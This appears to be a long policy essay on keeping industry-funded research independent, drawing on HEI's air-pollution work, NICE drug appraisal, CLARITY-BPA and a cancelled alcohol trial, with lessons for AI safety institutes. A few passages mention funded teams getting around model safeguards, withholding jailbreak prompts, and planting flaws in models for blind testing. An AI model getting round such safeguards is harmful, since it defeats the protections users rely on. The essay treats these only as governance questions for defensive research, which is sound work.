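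The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* divides the work of Krewski's team into two stages, replication and sensitivity analysis. For the replication, the team first audited a sample of the original records. Among 250 deaths in the Six Cities Study, it found two mismatched dates and two mismatched causes. Mismatches were more common in answers about dust and fumes at work, affecting about 6% of the 249 questionnaires checked. The team then recalculated the original results and got nearly the same numbers. For the American Cancer Society study, it found an extra risk of 18% in the most polluted city (95% confidence interval 9% to 26%), compared with the original 17% (8% to 27%).

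In the second stage, the team tried to make the result go away. It tested whether differences between the cities, such as the quality of medical care, could explain the deaths, and used other statistical models. The link with fine particles survived, but the new analyses complicated it in three ways, as HEI's vice president told the Senate (O'Keefe (2002), in *Health Effects of Particulate Matter*):

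- The effect seemed to be larger among people with less education.
- It shrank, without disappearing, once the team allowed for the fact that neighbouring cities resemble each other.
- Sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, was also associated with deaths.

Because of the third finding, people could still dispute which pollutant was to blame. A reanalysis can show that the original researchers calculated honestly and that their result does not depend on one choice of model, but it cannot account for every difference between cities.

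### What the reanalysis did for the fine-particle limits

HEI published the reanalysis in 2000, three years after the EPA set the limits, so it could not have led to them. But it helped the agency defend the limits and gave later reviews firmer evidence. HEI also funded an 18-year follow-up of the American Cancer Society participants in 116 cities, according to the engine-emissions website DieselNet.

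The EPA has since lowered the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. By then the main question was whether particles still did harm at levels the law allowed. HEI had picked three teams to study this in the United States, Canada and Europe, with data on about 100 million people. The studies linked low levels to illness and death too, but the size and shape of the relationship varied within and between them. In November 2025 the EPA, under new leadership, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the 2024 limit, arguing that the agency had set it without the thorough review the law requires.

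The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has also published a correction that favoured industry. It had funded a study of daily deaths in the 90 largest American cities, which estimated that deaths rose by 0.41% for every extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre. In 2002 the Johns Hopkins University researchers who had done the study discovered that a widely used statistical program had inflated the estimate, and they corrected it to 0.21%. HEI convened reviewers to check the new calculations, and O'Keefe reported the lower number to the Senate while that work was still under way. According to an HEI special report, researchers at Health Canada had also found problems with the method, and HEI later reviewed other studies that had used it.

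HEI's peer review had missed the fault, so its two committees do not always catch errors. But HEI published both the correction and the reanalysis, though a funder that wanted tighter limits would have had a reason to play down the first, and one that wanted looser limits the second. These are only two cases, but they are better evidence of HEI's independence in practice than its written rules are.

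### HEI's rules beside those of the Alignment Project

| Channel | HEI | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Funders suggest topics and comment on draft calls, and a research committee decides | UK AISI sets the priorities, and its staff suggest changes to shortlisted proposals |
| Choice of researcher | The research committee selects after outside scoring, and the board approves | UK AISI staff draw up the shortlist, a panel recommends and a board decides. Funders may score full applications by their own criteria |
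| Conduct | HEI's committee and staff oversee studies, and outside auditors check some of them | UK AISI staff hold regular calls, and payment depends on milestones |
| Publication | HEI publishes all results with an independent critique | Researchers own their results, but funders may restrict publication case by case |
| Renewal | Funders decide every five years whether to go on supporting HEI | The fund can extend a single grant, or stop it and reclaim money |

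The largest difference between HEI and an AI fund is in publication. HEI can publish more easily because research on soot does not help anyone do harm with it. An AI fund that copied HEI's rule would need a narrow exception for details that could help an attacker, and someone other than the funders would have to apply it.

A carmaker that disliked one of HEI's studies could not cancel it and would have to withdraw from the whole programme instead. This protects individual researchers but puts the pressure on HEI's management, which needs every funder to renew its support.

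### Criticisms and HEI's replies

The first criticism is that the funders still influence what HEI studies. HEI uses its five-year plan to seek funding for those years, so the plan has to appeal to the funders. HEI acknowledges that it has broadened its scope partly "to respond to sponsor concerns", but says that it also consults campaign groups, other officials and academics, and that its committees make the final choice. Outsiders would need to know which topics the committees turned down, and who had proposed them, to judge how much the funders' wishes count.

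HEI's energy programme is a harder test, because its *Sponsors* page lists the oil and gas companies ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton, along with the EPA and a foundation. The programme began with studies of how much pollution and noise reaches people near wells, and left the health effects for later. Research normally follows this order, since there is little point in looking for illness where nobody is exposed, but it also postpones the question that would worry the companies most.

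The first results, described in the Health Effects Institute's annual report for 2025, do not all favour the industry. One study suggested that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps limit harmful exposure. Another found that oil and gas operations were the main source of air pollution around its study sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. A third, in Pennsylvania, linked small increases in barium and strontium levels in water to leaks or spills.

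Critics can also object that joint research helps an industry delay regulation or look respectable. A company that asks for a reanalysis looks reasonable and may gain a few years before anyone enforces the rule. In the fine-particle case, the EPA set the limits without waiting for HEI. The first measures to meet them were only getting under way in 2002, but lawsuits and a shortage of monitoring equipment also held them up, so the reanalysis does not explain the whole delay.

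A carmaker can seek respectability by mentioning its support for HEI in an advertisement. HEI's main defence is that it takes no position on policy, so no funder can quote it for or against a rule. Greenbaum adds that if HEI did recommend policies, people might read its later results as a defence of those recommendations.

Arrangements without an intermediary like HEI have caused more trouble. One of the NIH's institutes accepted a gift from the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, for research on the health effects of chemicals, and an EPA office ran a similar collaboration. Both raised concerns that the council could influence research affecting its members. GAO's *Federal Research* (2005) called on both agencies to improve their checks for conflicts of interest. The council now helps pay for HEI's summer student fellowships, which HEI funds separately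 from its research.

### The EPA's ban on advisers with grants

HEI's founders designed it for a dispute between the EPA and an industry. They had less reason to expect that the EPA's own leaders might turn against the agency's scientists. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, the EPA administrator under President Trump, barred anyone who held an EPA grant from the agency's advisory committees, which review the science behind EPA rules, including the limits on fine particles. Pruitt said advisers had received $77 million in grants over three years while they served, and that they could not be independent of an agency that was paying them.

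The argument deserves a serious answer because it raises the earlier concern about funding renewal. An adviser might also end up judging evidence from their own agency-funded study.

The weakness of the argument for the ban is that it leaves out what the funder wants. If grants made advisers eager to please the EPA, those serving in 2017 should have been eager to please Pruitt, who wanted fewer regulations. A supporter of the ban could reply that grant-holders want strict rules whoever is in charge, because strict rules create demand for research. That theory about scientists' careers could be right, but Pruitt offered no evidence that advisers with grants had given worse advice than others.

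The directive was also lopsided, because it exempted grant-holders at state, tribal and local agencies and did not similarly bar people funded by industry. A committee chosen under it would have lost many of the university researchers who knew most about air pollution and kept any members who worked for polluters.

Greenbaum had argued against such rules five years earlier. Many of the best experts have taken money from several sources, and Greenbaum thought neither EPA nor industry funding should disqualify them unless they had a real and current conflict. In line with this view, HEI excludes its funders' employees from its committees, but not everyone who has ever had a grant from those funders.

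Scientists and campaign groups sued. One plaintiff, Robyn Wilson of Ohio State University, had refused to give up an EPA grant and lost a seat on the Science Advisory Board. The main rulings came within three months of each other in 2020:

- In February a federal judge in New York ruled against the EPA in a case brought by the Natural Resources Defense Council. The agency had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier view that a grant was not in itself a conflict. The judge later struck down the ban.
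- In March an appeals court in Boston revived a case by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which a lower court had dismissed.
- In April the appeals court in Washington, in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, also found that the EPA had failed to justify the change.

The EPA then stopped defending the directive. The courts had ruled only on whether the agency gave adequate reasons, not on whether a grant compromises an adviser, so a later administrator with a better explanation could try again.

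An EPA administrator can change the advice the agency gets by replacing its advisers, even without a rule about grants. In March 2021 Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed every member of the agency's two main science committees and invited new applications. The second Trump administration dismissed their successors in January 2025.

A ban like Pruitt's would be especially harmful to an AI institute. If UK AISI applied it to the Alignment Project, the institute could not take advice from any of the 60 teams it funded, and the people still eligible to advise it would include many employees of AI companies.

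### The dispute over access to study data

Arguments over the Six Cities data continued after the reanalysis. The limits were costly for operators of fossil-fuel power plants, who, unlike the carmakers, were not founding partners of HEI. Members of Congress kept demanding the records and accused the EPA of relying on "secret science", a campaign that Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes.

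In 2018 the EPA proposed to base its most important rules only on studies whose data outsiders could obtain and check. Supporters argued that the public should not have to obey rules based on data it could not see. Opponents replied that researchers had promised privacy to the people they studied, sometimes decades earlier, and that removing names might not keep those people anonymous. They suspected that the proposal was really meant to exclude the studies that had justified the limits on fine particles.

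The final rule, issued in January 2021, was milder. It required the EPA to give more weight to studies with data that others could use to check the results, and allowed the administrator to grant exceptions. A federal judge in Montana ruled that the EPA had been wrong to treat the rule as an internal procedure that could take effect at once, and then cancelled it at the new administration's request, less than a month after it was issued. President Trump revived the idea in May 2025 with an order on "gold standard science" directing agencies to publish the data behind influential research, with exceptions for privacy and security.

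HEI's reanalysis had shown that outsiders can check a study without its data being made public, since Krewski's team saw all the data and the private records stayed confidential. Critics can fairly object that only one team got access, so a rival team with different assumptions could not test them on the same data. This kind of check also takes years and requires a referee both sides trust.

AI institutes face a similar choice when a funded team finds a way around a model's safeguards. Publishing the exact prompts could help attackers, but without them, readers can't check the result. A second team, chosen by neither the institute nor the developer, could repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement and publish whether it got the same result.

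### Cuts to EPA research and to HEI's grant

In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which had managed the agency's partnership with HEI, and move some of the work to a new office. David Cash, the former EPA official who led the credibility and legitimacy study mentioned above, warned that this could leave states without research they need, according to The Daily Climate's *EPA dismantles decades of work on environmental justice*.

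The agency also cancelled outside projects. Truthout's *This Researcher Studied How Climate Change Hurts Children* describes how Jane Clougherty, who studies the health effects of air pollution and extreme heat, learned of the cancellation by email. In May 2026 environmental groups requested documents to find out why the EPA had ended a contract for a scientific report on the combined effects of pollution and other threats to health. The agency gave no public notice or explanation, according to NYU Law's *Environmental Groups Probe EPA's Abrupt Halt to Scientific Report on Cumulative Impacts* (2026). Both accounts come from people who opposed the decisions, but the cancellations show that a regulator can stop research before there is any result to suppress.

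Congress has resisted the largest cuts. The White House proposed to reduce the EPA's budget for fiscal year 2026 by 54.4%, which EDGI's *Burning Down the EPA* (2025) describes as the most ambitious cut any administration had sought for the agency. Congress provided $8.8 billion instead. For 2027 the White House asked for $4.2 billion, according to Just Climate's *Highlights from FY 27 EPA Budget Proposal*, and in June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed a 20% cut. These figures are for the whole agency, and research could lose proportionally more or less.

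HEI's core grant had already been losing value. The EPA awarded it $25 million for 2015 to 2020, as EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records, and the same sum for the next five years, according to EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*. Inflation therefore cut what the money could buy. The Health Effects Institute's accounts then show a sharper change:

| Income, years to 30 June | 2024 | 2025 |
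|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the core programme | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |

The EPA's core grant fell by almost half, while industry's contribution barely changed. If all the industry money went to the core programme, the EPA's share of their joint funding dropped from 45% to 30%. The accounts do not separate carmakers from oil companies, so the EPA's true share may be somewhat higher.

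HEI gives no reason for the fall, and politics may have had little to do with it. The five-year grant ran out in March 2025, three months before the financial year ended. But at the grant's average of $5 million a year, nine months would have brought in about $3.8 million, so the expiry alone would not explain the drop unless HEI had spent more of the grant in earlier years.

The EPA's total payments to HEI rose by about 10%, because the energy contracts more than doubled. HEI has the same promise of independence for this work, but a contract usually gives an agency more say over the subject than a grant does. Even if an institute keeps its firewall intact, its funders could still move their money to a programme they prefer.

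HEI has small reserves of its own. It spent $2.2 million more than it received in the year to June 2024, and $2.5 million more the following year. Over those two years its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million, of which only $2.1 million was free of donors' restrictions.

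## Case histories from drug appraisal, bisphenol A and an alcohol trial

HEI's rules keep its funders out of individual studies. Other public bodies have assigned control differently. In English drug appraisal, academics under contract check the evidence a company has produced. In an American programme on bisphenol A, university teams studied animals from a regulator's laboratory. In an American trial of moderate drinking, officials brought alcohol companies into the research when they were supposed to keep them away from it.

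### Drug appraisal in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new drugs the National Health Service (NHS) in England has to pay for. Most of the evidence comes from the company that sells the drug. NICE therefore has an outside assessment group, usually at a university, look for weaknesses in the company's submission.

NICE (2022) sets out the steps in a manual last updated in March 2026. NICE first consults on the question, including which patients the drug is for and which existing treatments to compare it with. The company then submits a review of the clinical evidence, including any unpublished studies it knows of, and an economic model of the drug's costs and benefits. NICE and the assessment group have 21 days to ask for missing analyses, and the company normally has 14 days to reply. The group can rerun the company's model with different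 assumptions.

The group is responsible for the content of its report, although it uses a template agreed with NICE. The company can check the report for factual errors before an independent committee discusses it, usually in public. Company representatives answer the committee's questions but leave before it decides. NICE staff stay in the room but take no part in the decision.

The groups get much of this work through a separate funder, the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR). NIHR's *Early Market Engagement* describes a programme that keeps expert "standing groups" under contract, so that NICE does not have to commission each critique separately. This makes it harder for NICE to punish a group for an unwelcome report. But the separation is incomplete, because in November 2024 NICE advertised its own contracts, worth about £3.3 million, for outside assessment and technical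 support (NICE, 2024). The health department also funds NIHR, oversees NICE and is responsible for the NHS budget, so a drug company could suspect the groups of favouring the NHS, which buys the drugs.

NICE's conflict rules depend on a person's role. Committee members declare their interests before each appraisal, and NICE excludes anyone with a conflict from the rest of it. Its policy for staff also covers the "evidence contractors" who supply evidence to its committees. The company has the largest interest, but NICE lets company representatives attend to correct factual errors and answer questions about the evidence.

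### How often the critique affects the decision

The best evidence comes from *The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus, 2017), which covers 100 appraisals that NICE completed between 2009 and 2014. It compares the Evidence Review Groups' reports with NICE's draft and final recommendations. In 93 of the appraisals, the group ran at least one new analysis of the drug's value for money. In about a third of those 93, the group corrected a plain error in the company's model, and in 89% it tested a matter of judgement, such as how often patients would need heart checks.

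| | Draft recommendation | Final recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the group's analyses | 97% | 94% |
| Analyses clearly influenced the recommendation | 72% | 47% |
| Committee preferred the group's cost estimate | 36% | 27% |
| Committee preferred the company's cost estimate | 11% | 23% |

The first two rows leave out appraisals in which the group ran no new analyses. In the last two rows, the remaining committees used both estimates, preferred neither, or did not make their source clear.

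The appraisal of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents strokes, helps explain why the influence seems to fade. NICE measures value as the cost of each extra year of life in full health. The company put this at £18,883 compared with warfarin, the standard treatment. The assessment group ran 21 alternative analyses, with estimates as high as £62,568, and the committee's draft accepted that the cost could be that high. The company then did more work, and the committee settled on a range of £2,870 to £29,500, which it could accept as good value. The final decision relied on the newer figures, but the company might never have produced them without the assessment group's critique.

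Other companies offered a discount after the draft in 23 appraisals, and in 15 of these NICE then made its recommendation more favourable. Only 14 of the 81 drafts supported the drug, but NICE eventually recommended 72 of the 100 drugs, some of them for a narrower group of patients.

These figures do not show how many decisions the critiques reversed. Carroll and colleagues counted an influence whenever a committee explicitly cited the group's analysis in explaining its recommendation, but the committee might have decided the same way without it. To measure the critiques' effect, NICE could ask some committees to record a provisional decision before they read the critique.

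The study's researchers also had a stake in its findings. The two teams that did the coding, at Sheffield and York, had written nearly a third of the critiques, though neither coded its own. NICE commissioned the study and NIHR paid for it, according to the fuller report, *The use of exploratory analyses* (Kaltenthaler, Carroll and colleagues, 2016). However, an analysis by the drug industry's trade association, ABPI, offers some support. *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) reports that the deciding cost estimate used to be closer to the assessment group's in 55% of appraisals, and that this share has since risen.

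Companies can also try to change the rules that the critics apply. In a recent round of suggestions for updating its methods, NICE received ten from manufacturers, six from trade associations and five from assessment groups. This does not show that NICE adopted the companies' suggestions, but the companies clearly have more staff available to make them.

The lesson of drug appraisal is that a company can safely supply much of the evidence if people it does not pay can rework that evidence before anyone makes a decision. An AI institute could apply this to developers' reports on the safety of their own models. A research council would pay several standing groups, and each would read the report and rerun a sample of the developer's tests. The groups would need the underlying data, because a summary would rarely reveal the kind of error that reviewers found in a third of the drug models.

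AI institutes would find it harder to copy NICE's power over companies. If a company does not submit adequate evidence, NICE can end the appraisal and tell the NHS that it cannot recommend the drug, which costs the company sales. UK AISI and US CAISI have no such penalty, though the EU AI Office can demand information and impose fines. Drug appraisers also share an accepted measure of value, whereas two groups checking the same AI model might disagree about what to measure.

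### CLARITY-BPA: one set of rats and two interpretations

Industry and government had paid for different kinds of study on bisphenol A, so the 2005 count of studies by funder could not separate the effect of funding from the effect of methods. American health agencies began developing CLARITY-BPA in 2010 to try to settle the matter by having researchers who did each kind of study examine the same animals.

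The programme had two parts. A laboratory of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran the core study, a two-year rat test that followed official guidelines and measured standard outcomes such as organ weights and tissue damage. The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, which is part of the NIH, paid university researchers to look for subtler effects on the brain, the heart, behaviour and hormones. According to *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)*, 14 academic laboratories were sent samples without knowing which treatment each animal had received.

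This design removed several earlier reasons for disagreement. Everyone used the same strain, doses and housing. *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* reports that the FDA laboratory checked cages and other materials for stray bisphenol A, which could have contaminated the untreated animals. The core study also included a synthetic oestrogen as a positive control. It had clear effects, as *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors* points out, so these rats could respond to oestrogen, unlike the animals in some earlier industry studies.

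Sharing the animals also meant that any mistake the FDA laboratory made in breeding or dosing them would have affected all 14 university teams. Although the FDA did not control the grantees' money, it controlled their research material and had already declared bisphenol A safe at the levels found in food.

### The dispute over low doses

The FDA laboratory found no clear harm at low doses. *A comprehensive review on the carcinogenic potential of bisphenol A* reports a possible link between the highest dose, 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, and damage to the female reproductive tract and the male pituitary gland. People typically take in less than 0.5 micrograms per kilogram a day from food, which is less than 1/50,000 of that dose.

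The argument was about the lowest dose, 2.5 micrograms. Some results at that dose differed from those of untreated rats, including a higher rate of mammary tumours in one group. The core study's authors gave these differences little weight because they did not grow with the dose or form a consistent pattern. Many of the academics replied that a small amount of a hormone can have an effect that a larger amount does not. Critics of the FDA's view also point to effects at the lowest dose in the brain, prostate, ovary and heart. One university team, however, found no significant change in the immune cells it studied.

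Chance could explain some of the scattered results. Suppose each of the 14 laboratories took 20 measurements at each of five doses and compared them with untreated animals. Of those 1,400 comparisons, about 70 would look statistically significant even if bisphenol A did nothing. But these false positives should be spread evenly, with about 14 at each dose. A large excess at the lowest dose would need another explanation, which could be bisphenol A or some unnoticed difference in that group of rats. Because the laboratories shared animals, agreement between them would not rule out such a difference.

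The FDA gave its view before most of this evidence was available. In February 2018, when the draft report of the core study was released, the agency's deputy commissioner for foods, Stephen Ostroff, announced that its initial review supported its position that authorised uses of bisphenol A were safe. Several grantees objected that the programme existed to combine the two kinds of evidence, and that the FDA had drawn a reassuring conclusion from its own half of the evidence. The agency could fairly answer that it had called the review initial and that the public would want to know what a published draft meant. Still, anyone who later read the academic results would see them as a challenge to an official position. *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* dates the programme's final report to 2021, three years after the announcement.

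The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), by contrast, concluded in 2023 that exposure to bisphenol A through food was a health concern. It set a safe daily intake of 0.2 nanograms per kilogram, 20,000 times lower than its previous limit. Regulators in North America, Australia and Asia still consider an intake of up to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram, 2,500 times EFSA's limit, to pose no significant risk.

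EFSA's decision does not prove that the grantees were right about CLARITY-BPA. Its assessment, *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, included the programme's data along with many other studies, and EFSA based the new limit on changes in a type of immune cell that CLARITY-BPA had not measured. The European Medicines Agency, which regulates drugs, disagreed with EFSA's method. Neither this dispute between two public bodies nor the one between the FDA and the academics in the United States was simply between industry and government.

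CLARITY-BPA shows that partners should agree, before the results arrive, on how to combine them and on who may announce a conclusion and when. The project's partners had agreed on the animals and the doses, but not on how much weight to give an unexpected university result against a standard test. *Advancing human health risk assessment* explains that this is difficult even with goodwill on both sides, because the two kinds of study differ in size, the outcomes they measure and how fully they report their data.

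An AI institute could copy most of the design. It could run its standard tests on one fixed version of a model while funded teams searched the same version for failures those tests would miss. It could also give the teams several models, some with a planted flaw, without revealing which. This would be easier than with rats, because a model can be copied exactly as many times as needed. The institute should wait for the teams to report before giving any public verdict, except to warn of an urgent danger.

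CLARITY-BPA's timetable would be too slow for studying AI models. It took about eight years to produce a draft of its core study, and an AI developer would replace a model many times in that period. The institute would also need the developer's permission to share an unreleased model.

### How officials sought money for the moderate-drinking trial

The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial was meant to test whether a daily drink protects against heart disease and diabetes. About 7,800 people would either have one drink a day or abstain. Observational studies cannot settle this, because moderate drinkers differ from abstainers in many other ways, such as income and existing illness.

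The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), part of the NIH, promised $20 million for the trial. Five drinks companies, including Heineken and Diageo, were to provide $67.7 million, according to MDLinx's *NIH withdrawal from controversial trial leaves the question*. The companies gave the money to the Foundation for the NIH, a charity that raises private funds for the agency. On paper, this kept them separate from the researchers, who ran the trial with a grant from the NIH.

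NIAAA officials had been talking to the industry since 2013, before there was a grant. CMAJ's *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”* reports that the officials told executives the trial could provide the evidence needed to recommend alcohol "as part of a healthy diet". *NIH Shuts Down Controversial Alcohol Study, Citing Improper Ties To Alcohol Industry*, a summary by Movendi International, which campaigns against alcohol harm, describes emails from 2014 in which the future lead researcher answered drinks companies' questions about the methods.

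The officials also favoured particular scientists. Two or three researchers helped shape the call for proposals while NIAAA staff were writing it, and later led the trial. NIAAA did not present the call at an open meeting of its advisory council, where other scientists might have objected. Some of its staff also hid key facts from colleagues and from the foundation, according to the review quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following 'significant process irregularities'* (2018).

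### How the money affected the design

The trial could have produced accurate data and still given a misleading picture of alcohol. Its main outcomes were heart disease and diabetes, where moderate drinking had seemed most likely to help. The reviewers doubted that the trial could detect harms such as cancer.

A trial of this size can be likely to detect a benefit but unlikely to detect a harm, as an invented example shows. If each group has 3,900 people, and heart disease affects 10% of the abstainers and 8.5% of the drinkers, there would be 390 cases among the abstainers and about 332 among the drinkers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, so the trial would probably detect the benefit. If a particular cancer affects 1% of the abstainers and drinking raises the risk by a tenth, there would be 39 cases among the abstainers and about 43 among the drinkers.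 Chance alone would produce a gap of nine or more about a third of the time, so nobody would notice a gap of four. The investigators could then truthfully report a benefit and no significant increase in cancer.

Most trials have too few participants to detect rare harms, so this weakness alone does not prove bad intent. The reviewers concluded from what officials had written and done that NIAAA staff appeared to have deliberately framed the scientific case to favour a benefit. *The emperor has no clothes*, which sums up a research programme on the alcohol industry, goes further, arguing that seeking such large sums from drinks companies had itself biased the trial.

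### What the NIH's review found

The New York Times reported the contacts in March 2018, about a month after the trial began in earnest. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, ordered two reviews, one by the agency's management office and one by a working group of his advisory committee. In June the working group recommended ending the trial, and Collins agreed. By then the trial had spent $11.8 million of the private donations, according to Healio (2018).

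The working group doubted that anyone would find the trial's results credible, given how officials had planned it. Even if better analysis could have fixed the problems with the data, it would have made little difference. If the trial had favoured moderate drinking, people would always have suspected that the industry had paid for that result.

In its follow-up report, NIH (2018) stated that neither review had found a problem with the foundation's written agreement for the trial. The firewall still failed, because it covered the money but not the earlier conversations. The public could not easily have noticed the companies' involvement, since the official trial registry named only NIAAA as the sponsor, although the foundation listed the companies on its website.

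The NIH proposed several remedies:

- Institutes would present planned calls for proposals at open meetings, and outside scientists would not help to write them.
- Staff who wanted a partnership would have to describe their earlier contacts with possible donors.
- The agency would keep a central list of partners it had turned down, so that a company refused by one institute could not quietly try another.
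- The NIH would make the final decisions on a trial's design and analysis.

The last of these would not have helped here, since NIH officials themselves had courted the companies. The first two address that failure better, because they let people outside the institute see what its staff are doing.

Because the trial was stopped, the question of how moderate drinking affects health has stayed open for years longer than it might have. When the US National Academies later reviewed the research, none of their conclusions reached a high level of certainty. Their *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* explains that high certainty was unlikely without a randomised trial. Another trial, UNATI, is now comparing moderate drinking with giving up alcohol.

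The lesson for an AI institute is that a public body between a company and a researcher protects the research only if someone also monitors its staff. Officials who want a project to happen have a reason to please whoever can pay for it. So the staff who raise money from AI companies should not write the call for proposals or choose the researchers, and the institute should publish a log of its contacts with donors, starting with the first meeting.

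Refusing industry money would solve less of the problem for AI than for alcohol. The NIH could have paid for a smaller trial itself and bought the drinks in a shop. An institute that turned down a developer's money might still need the developer's unreleased model, so it would also have to log and limit negotiations over access. The drinks companies also stood to gain from one particular answer, which is less true of an AI company unless the study tests its own product.

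### Why well-known cases overrepresent failure

Newspapers rarely report that a partnership between government and industry went as planned. If, hypothetically, 50 of 1,000 such partnerships went badly wrong, and journalists reported half of the failures but only 1% of the successes, the public would hear of 25 failures and about 10 successes. Roughly 72% of the well-known cases would be failures, although only 5% of all the partnerships had failed.

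The alcohol trial became famous through this kind of reporting, and CLARITY-BPA is well known partly because its participants fell out. The drug appraisals are a better guide to ordinary practice because Carroll and colleagues studied 100 consecutive appraisals rather than picking the most dramatic. But their set leaves out appraisals that never produced guidance. Kaltenthaler and colleagues cite earlier research showing that NICE had suspended or ended a third of the topics referred to it in the first four years of the process.

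The bias can also run the other way, because an undiscovered failure looks like a success. Without the newspaper report and the doubts of a few people inside the NIH, the alcohol trial might have ended with a respectable paper. The NIH did plan a check that could give a true failure rate when it told its institutes to examine all their partnerships with companies and charities from the previous 24 months. An AI institute could review its co-funding arrangements every two years and publish how many it had examined and how many had gone wrong.

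## Tracing whether commissioned research reaches policy

The academics' critiques for NICE are easy to trace through to a decision because NICE publishes both. Most commissioned research is harder to trace, and some of its influence leaves no record.

### Three ways policymakers use research

The sociologist Carol Weiss argued in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) that people who look only for decisions that research has changed will miss much of its influence. She listed seven kinds of use, which later writers usually reduce to three. The table applies them to the earlier example of a study on whether attackers could trick the AI agents that help run an electricity grid.

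| Type of use | What might happen after the grid study | What an outsider could find |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental: research changes a decision | The regulator drops a plan to let the agents cut off supply without human approval | Draft rules from before and after the study |
| Conceptual: research changes how people understand a problem | Officials start to treat the agents as a security risk and not only as a way to save money | New terms and questions in later documents, often with no citation |
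| Symbolic: research justifies a choice already made | A minister who has already decided on the rule cites the study when announcing it | A citation that first appears after the decision |

Weiss thought that social research probably reached policy most often through conceptual use. Mistaken findings can spread among officials in the same way, and Weiss warned that the result might be "endarkenment". Weiss did not object to politicians citing research for a position they already held, as long as nobody distorted the research and their opponents could read it too.

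The three-part version leaves out one use of research that matters for AI. An agency under pressure to act can cite research in progress as a reason to wait. A government funding 60 projects on alignment could answer calls for a law this way, and the projects would then have affected policy before they produced any results.

### How assessors follow a study into policy

An assessor can start from a finished study and search later laws, guidance and speeches for mentions of it, or start from a decision and work backwards through the documents behind it. Both methods depend on citations, so they miss most cases where research changed how officials think about an issue. Interviews can fill this gap, but researchers tend to overestimate their influence, and officials may not remember where an idea came from.

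In the 1990s, the health economists Martin Buxton and Stephen Hanney combined these methods in the payback framework. It covers five kinds of benefit: knowledge, better future research, better-informed policy, better health or services, and wider economic gains. The assessor follows a project from the choice of topic to its final effects by collecting documents and interviewing people. For the grid study, the assessor would find out who asked the question, what the team published, whether the regulator used it, whether grid operators obeyed the new rule and whether fewer attacks then succeeded. Unlike a citation count, such a case study can show where a project stalled.

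The choice of method can greatly change the measured rate of influence. Suppose that 30 of 100 studies influenced policy. Official documents cite 12 of those 30, and they also cite 5 of the other 70 for show. The lead researchers claim influence for 27 of the 30, and sincerely but mistakenly claim it for 28 of the 70. An assessor who counts citations would report a rate of 17%, while one who surveys the researchers would report 55%.

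### What the Health Technology Assessment programme achieved

The best-known application of the framework is to the NHS Health Technology Assessment programme, which since 1993 has paid academics to find out which treatments work and are worth their cost. In *An assessment of the impact of the NHS Health Technology Assessment Programme*, Hanney, Buxton and colleagues (2007) examined its first ten years by surveying lead researchers and writing 16 detailed case studies. They scored each case's impact before and after interviewing the researcher, to see how much the interview added to the documents.

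All the NICE reports examined as case studies had some effect on national policy, as did more than half of the other reports examined. Hanney and colleagues concluded that it was important for research to have a customer, meaning a body ready to receive and use the results. This is close to Rothschild's customer, except that academics on the programme's panels helped decide which topics to fund.

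A later review suggests that these rates are high. *The impact on healthcare, policy and practice from 36 multi-project research programmes* (2017), by Hanney, Greenhalgh and colleagues, compared health research programmes in 11 countries and two multinational programmes. Where assessors had looked for effects on policy, they reported them for an average of 35% of projects, with individual programmes ranging from 5% to 100%. The average for effects on clinical practice was 32%. The review attributed part of the variation to how closely programmes worked with the users of their research, and part to how and when assessors measured impact.

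Commissioned research is more likely to be used when it has a standing customer. The customer asks about decisions it has to make soon, so the answer arrives in time to inform them. It also has staff whose job is to read the report. At NICE, the committee must also consider the assessment group's work and explain its recommendation in public.

Some of this advantage comes from the way assessors count. NICE's process uses the reports written for it, so "some effect on policy" is less impressive for one of them than for a trial that nobody in government had asked for. Carroll and colleagues counted only critiques that clearly influenced NICE's recommendations, and their figures were lower. Hanney helped devise the framework, apply it and review the results, and the programme published the 2007 assessment in its own journal. The difference between NICE reports and other projects is more convincing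 than either rate alone, because any general optimism among the assessors would have raised both.

### The record of research funded by UK AISI

The UK AI Security Institute says on its website that it works with outside researchers, developers and other governments partly "to shape global policymaking". Most of its visible influence so far comes from its own staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and with evaluation tools that non-profits in several countries have adopted. Findings like these take few steps to put to use, because a tester who finds a flaw tells the developer, who can fix it.

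No comparable public record exists for the institute's grant-holders. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, discussed AI at length before a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 and called UK AISI "a global asset", but did not mention any of the research it had paid for. The summary of the Commons business committee's November report praises UK AISI's work and the country's academic institutions, but does not mention that research either.

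It is too early to count this as a failure. UK AISI announced the 60 alignment awards only nine months before Burnham spoke, and some of those projects may run into 2028. The 20 projects on risks to society's wider systems began earlier and would make a fairer first test. An assessor could ask each team which officials or companies had received its results, then ask those recipients what they did with them. Asking both sides would catch some cases where people remember the research as more influential than it was.

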